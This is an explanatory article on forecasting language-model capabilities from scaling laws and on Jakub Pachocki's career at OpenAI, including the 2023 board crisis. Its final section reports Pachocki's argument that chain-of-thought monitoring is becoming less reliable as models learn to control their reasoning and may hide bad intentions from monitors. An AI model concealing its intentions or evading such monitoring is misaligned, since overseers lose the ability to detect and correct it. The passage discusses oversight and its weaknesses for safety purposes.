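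In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's scores from its losses on individual tokens and its accuracy so far. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Part of the improvement may come from using information that is lost when the token losses are averaged. But the method requires a model's early results, which makes the task easier than OpenAI's goal of making predictions before training GPT-4.

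### Forecasting reinforcement learning

All these forecasts concern pretraining, which now accounts for less of what a finished model can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can make models with similar pretraining compute perform very differently. For example, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the company's largest language model but did worse on most tests of dangerous capabilities than o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*, by Epoch AI, attributes GPT-5's lower training compute partly to OpenAI's decision to focus more on post-training.

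Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and learns from a score for each attempt. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the learning process keeps changing during training, so it is unclear whether the laws of pretraining should apply.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the problem (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training:

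*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ)

*R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

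These matches are impressive, but they cover only a two- or threefold increase in compute, and the forecasts came from the early part of the same run. The ceiling also depended on details of the method. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Such a forecast therefore applies to only one training recipe. Some recipes that looked better at first had lower ceilings.

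In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether such forecasts extend to other kinds of task. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Predictions for mathematics, the main subject of the training, held up well, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable.

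They also compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling. Over the first 200 steps, the two were often almost impossible to tell apart. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. At step 200, a forecaster would have had little basis for choosing between the two curves, and the choice matters more for longer-range forecasts.

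### The plan to register forecasts

OpenAI argued for forecasting capabilities partly on safety grounds. A developer who knows roughly what a model will be able to do can decide in advance how to test it, what safeguards it needs and whether to release it. Tests on a finished model reveal abilities only after the company has created them. In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that forecasting future capabilities "doesn't get nearly enough attention relative to its potential impact".

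This argument is sound, but the HumanEval forecast did only a little to meet the need, because writing short Python functions is not especially dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, covers areas such as biological and chemical threats and cybersecurity. Success in these areas often requires a long series of correct steps, so small models may fail every time. Accurate forecasts also help a company spend money on larger models with more confidence, which is useful to its business whether or not it makes the models safer.

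In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to refine its methods and "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins". It hoped this would become a common goal in the field. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a forecast for a later model, although it may have made some privately or included them in less prominent documents.

The nearest public equivalent concerns GPT-4.5. On the day of its release, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*, that the company projects a new model's performance from all the models it has trained before. He said that GPT-4.5 had performed as expected, and that its name reflected this because the improvement matched what OpenAI would predict for a "4.5". But he described the projection after the result was known and, in the published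 part of the interview, gave no figures for the projection or the result.

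## Did GPT-4 raise Pachocki's standing inside OpenAI?

Leading GPT-4's pretraining very probably helped Pachocki's career, but there is no direct public evidence that he was promoted because of it. Altman made him director of research in autumn 2023, about seven months after GPT-4 came out, and chief scientist in May 2024. OpenAI and Altman have since listed GPT-4 among his main achievements. But Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in November 2023 that the first promotion was for "research breakthroughs". By then Pachocki was also working on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

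### Before and after GPT-4

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Pachocki joins OpenAI and works on OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, whose pretraining he led |
| October 2023 | He becomes director of research |
| 17 November 2023 | He resigns after the board removes Altman |
| Late November 2023 | He returns, as Altman does |
| 14 May 2024 | He becomes chief scientist |

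Pachocki's first big project, an AI system that played the video game Dota 2, mattered a great deal to OpenAI's leaders. In June 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips so that OpenAI could beat the best human players. GeekWire found the request among the exhibits in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman followed up in August, telling Nadella that the result would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Microsoft's cloud executives thought the deal would cost far too much, and OpenAI went to Google instead. The system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019.

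The project was also part of OpenAI's strategic shift towards scaling. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki dated this shift to around 2017, when several projects kept improving as they got more compute. OpenAI then sought much more compute than it had planned for and concentrated on a few kinds of research that could use it. When OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment as chief scientist, it called him "instrumental" in the shift.

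Pachocki already had considerable standing before GPT-4. His role as pretraining lead was a sign of it, since OpenAI would hardly have given a run it could not repeat to someone whose judgement it doubted. Some of his influence after GPT-4 must therefore have come from the earlier work that got him the job.

### When he became director of research

Some online biographies say that Pachocki became research director in 2021 and led GPT-4 and OpenAI Five in that position, but OpenAI Five had won its championship match two years earlier. The mistake may come from a sentence in OpenAI's 2024 announcement that mentions both his time as director of research and his leadership of the two projects. Someone reading it quickly could think he held the title throughout.

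Reporting from the time gives a much later date. Just after Altman's removal, The New York Times wrote that Pachocki had been promoted to director of research "in recent weeks" (the Deccan Herald reprinted the article). Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that he had previously ranked below Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and now ranked alongside him. In December, Times reporters wrote that Altman had raised a researcher to Sutskever's level in October (the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran the article as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*). They did not name the researcher, but only Pachocki fits the description in the earlier report.

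October 2023 is therefore the better date for Pachocki's promotion to director. He may have had a more junior management title from 2021, which would help explain the confusion, but that would not have put him level with Sutskever. The date matters because it puts GPT-4 before the promotion. If he had been director since 2021, leading GPT-4 would have been part of the job and could not have helped him get it.

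### Why Altman promoted him

Most of the evidence that GPT-4 raised Pachocki's standing comes from OpenAI. Altman praised his part in the work when GPT-4 came out. The 2024 announcement listed GPT-4 first among the projects he had led, and Altman's September 2025 blog post, *Jakub and Szymon*, included GPT-4's pretraining in a short list of what Pachocki and Sidor had achieved. Outside OpenAI, the New York Times described him in November 2023 as someone who had "helped oversee GPT-4".

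All this makes it hard to believe that GPT-4 played no part, but neither the announcement nor the blog post gives a reason for either promotion. Companies usually list a new executive's best-known work, whatever led to the appointment, and GPT-4 was by far Pachocki's best-known project. Altman's list also seems roughly chronological, running from Dota 2 through GPT-4 to reasoning models and "new paradigms", so it is little help in judging which achievement he valued most.

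The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. If post-training took six months, GPT-4's pretraining must have ended by about September 2022, roughly a year before the promotion. Altman could have been slow to reward the work, or waited until GPT-4 had succeeded with the public, but something more recent would explain the date more easily.

Scott's email points to something more recent. He sent it to Nadella and other Microsoft colleagues early on Sunday 19 November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reprinted its opening from the court records. Scott was helping Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, with a timeline, and offered "our best understanding of what was going on". Scott thought Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over various issues, including Pachocki's promotion,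 which Scott attributed to "research breakthroughs". He did not mention GPT-4 in the passages that news outlets reported.

Pachocki's next project, on reasoning, was more clearly a research breakthrough than GPT-4, though GPT-4 could also be counted as one. GPT-4, by his own account, followed an old recipe, whereas the work on reasoning was new. In mid-2023, according to his essay, a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made OpenAI confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and Sidor spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. Altman credits Pachocki, Sidor, Sutskever and another researcher, Łukasz Kaiser, with driving the initial ideas.

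RLSlow's results came only a few months before the promotion, so Scott may well have had them in mind. This is an inference. Scott worked at another company, and Pachocki did not connect the project with his promotion.

The two explanations also overlap. Reasoning models start out as pretrained models, and Pachocki described the new training as unlocking an ability that pretrained models already had. He did not say which model RLSlow used. If it was GPT-4 or something close to it, his pretraining work helped make the later breakthrough possible. Most likely, GPT-4 made Pachocki an obvious candidate to run research, and the reasoning results had more to do with why Altman promoted him that autumn.

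Pachocki's appointment as chief scientist needs a separate explanation because it depended on Sutskever leaving. Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, reported the departure and the replacement together. As director of research, Pachocki was the natural successor. He had also resigned in protest when the board removed Altman, which Altman very likely remembered six months later. Nobody has shown that this loyalty decided the appointment, but it is at least as plausible a cause as his work on GPT-4, whose pretraining had ended more than a year and a half earlier.

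### The promotion and the conflict with Sutskever

In *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal traced the tension between Sutskever and Pachocki to 2021. Hagey reported that Sutskever started a team that year to work on what he thought OpenAI should do next, and that Pachocki began something very similar some months later. The teams merged, and Pachocki took over when Sutskever turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. On this account, both Pachocki's own results and Sutskever's change of interests contributed to Pachocki's rise.

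Hagey also reported that Altman promised each man he could set the direction of the company's research. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #12*, this cost OpenAI months of productivity.

Sutskever gave his own version under oath on 1 October 2025, when lawyers questioned him for Musk's lawsuit. Before the firing, he had sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. A lawyer read out the heading of the part that concerned Pachocki, which accused Altman of lying, of undermining Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and of "pitting Jakub against Ilya". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever explains the alleged lie in one sentence, saying that Altman had been telling him and Pachocki "conflicting things" about how OpenAI would be run. When the lawyer asked whether he had seen this as lying, Sutskever's own lawyer objected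 and the questioning moved on.

This agrees with Hagey's account, though the two may not be independent, since Hagey could have relied on people who knew the memo. Sutskever admitted that much of the memo rested on what Murati had told him, and that he had not checked it with the other people involved. He could better judge the Pachocki episode because he was part of it. He knew what Altman had said to him, but Pachocki or someone else would have had to tell him what Altman had said to Pachocki, and his testimony does not explain how he learned that.

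How Sutskever reacted to the promotion is less certain. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that he saw it as a slight and told several board members that he might quit, which they took as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman. The newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that he had threatened to quit "categorically false". Scott's email supports the claim that the promotion caused friction, but his knowledge was second-hand and Microsoft was not neutral. It had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, and by the evening before the email it had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary to support Altman.

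### Sutskever's reasons for acting

Sutskever's stated reasons for wanting Altman removed were much broader than Pachocki's rise. His memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of weakening his executives and setting them against each other. He testified that he thought the board should dismiss Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his testimony at the trial in May 2026, where he said Altman's behaviour did not help OpenAI towards "any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for the highly capable AI it aims to build.

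Many of the complaints had nothing to do with Pachocki. Thezvi's summary of Hagey's article includes these:

- Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety board, which reviewed new releases, had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, found that it had approved only one.
- He told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, did not need a safety review. The company's top lawyer denied saying so.
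- He did not tell the directors that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund. He said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons.
- He told Sutskever that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner to leave the board, which McCauley had not said.

The New York Times reported that McCauley called the last claim "absolutely false" when other directors asked her about it. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that this differed significantly from Altman's recollection.

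Sutskever's timeline is the strongest evidence against treating the promotion as the main cause. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened, so since November 2022 or earlier. That was before GPT-4's release and almost a year before Pachocki became director. Sutskever did not call this planning, because removal was not feasible until several directors friendly to Altman had left the board.

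Thezvi's summary, however, dates Sutskever's search for a replacement to Altman's conflicting promises. Both accounts can be true only if Altman made those promises well before the formal promotion. Sutskever was speaking almost two years later and had a reason to play down personal rivalry, but he was under oath, and his account also made him look as if he had waited a long time to move against his boss. The promotion probably added to an existing grievance.

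He also had doubts about how he and the board had handled it. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. When a lawyer asked about one of the claims he had taken from Murati, he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

### Resignation, return and succession

The board told Altman at noon on Friday 17 November 2023 that it was dismissing him. It also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as board chair, and he resigned that evening. Pachocki resigned soon afterwards. The Information reported that he, Sidor and Aleksander Madry, who ran a team assessing risks from AI, had told associates they were leaving. The New York Times counted all three among Altman's allies.

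The resignations were an early sign that the board might lose the people it needed to run the company. By Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever also signed it and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. In his message to staff, which OpenAI published, Altman called Pachocki, Sidor and Madry "exceptional talents" and said how happy he was that they had rejoined.

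Sutskever left the board and, on 14 May 2024, the company. Altman described him that day as one of the greatest minds of their generation and used almost the same words for Pachocki. In his farewell post, which Fortune (2024) reprinted, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati, and now also under Pachocki as the new leader of research.

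People tend to be generous in farewell posts, and this one praised Altman too, so it is weak evidence of what Sutskever really thought. Still, he did not have to mention Pachocki, and in the memo he had complained about how Altman treated the two of them. He later testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

### What the position now involves

As chief scientist, Pachocki now influences much more than how OpenAI trains a model. On 6 September 2026, in *An Alien Mind*, he called for AI companies to slow down. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared minimum safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also wanted governments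 to make international coordination a top priority.

His argument rests on a forecast. From OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expects that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones. Meanwhile, one of OpenAI's main safety methods is becoming less reliable. The company monitors its reasoning models by reading the text in which they work through a problem. It tries not to reward or punish that text in training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki gave three reasons why this now works less well:

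- Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.
- They are getting better at controlling their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining has made them much more capable even when they write no reasoning down.

The last of these is a cost of progress in the field where Pachocki made his name.

He also gave the best argument he knew for going fast: people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. He accepted this as a reason to build defences but not as an excuse for recklessness. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", but he gave no threshold and did not say who would decide.

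OpenAI was still moving quickly. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that the company had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. On the same day as the essay, OpenAI reported that its research organization was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, also discussed the two posts together. Altman shared the essay and called it important. Pachocki had already signed a July open letter asking the US government to help pace AI development.

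Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that this did not mean he thought a great acceleration was the right choice for researchers as a whole. His position gives him a large say in OpenAI's research direction. For example, OpenAI has chosen not to put extra effort into mathematics research because he and his colleagues consider automated AI and alignment research more urgent. He has much less control over whether other companies slow down, so he asked for rules that would apply to all of them.
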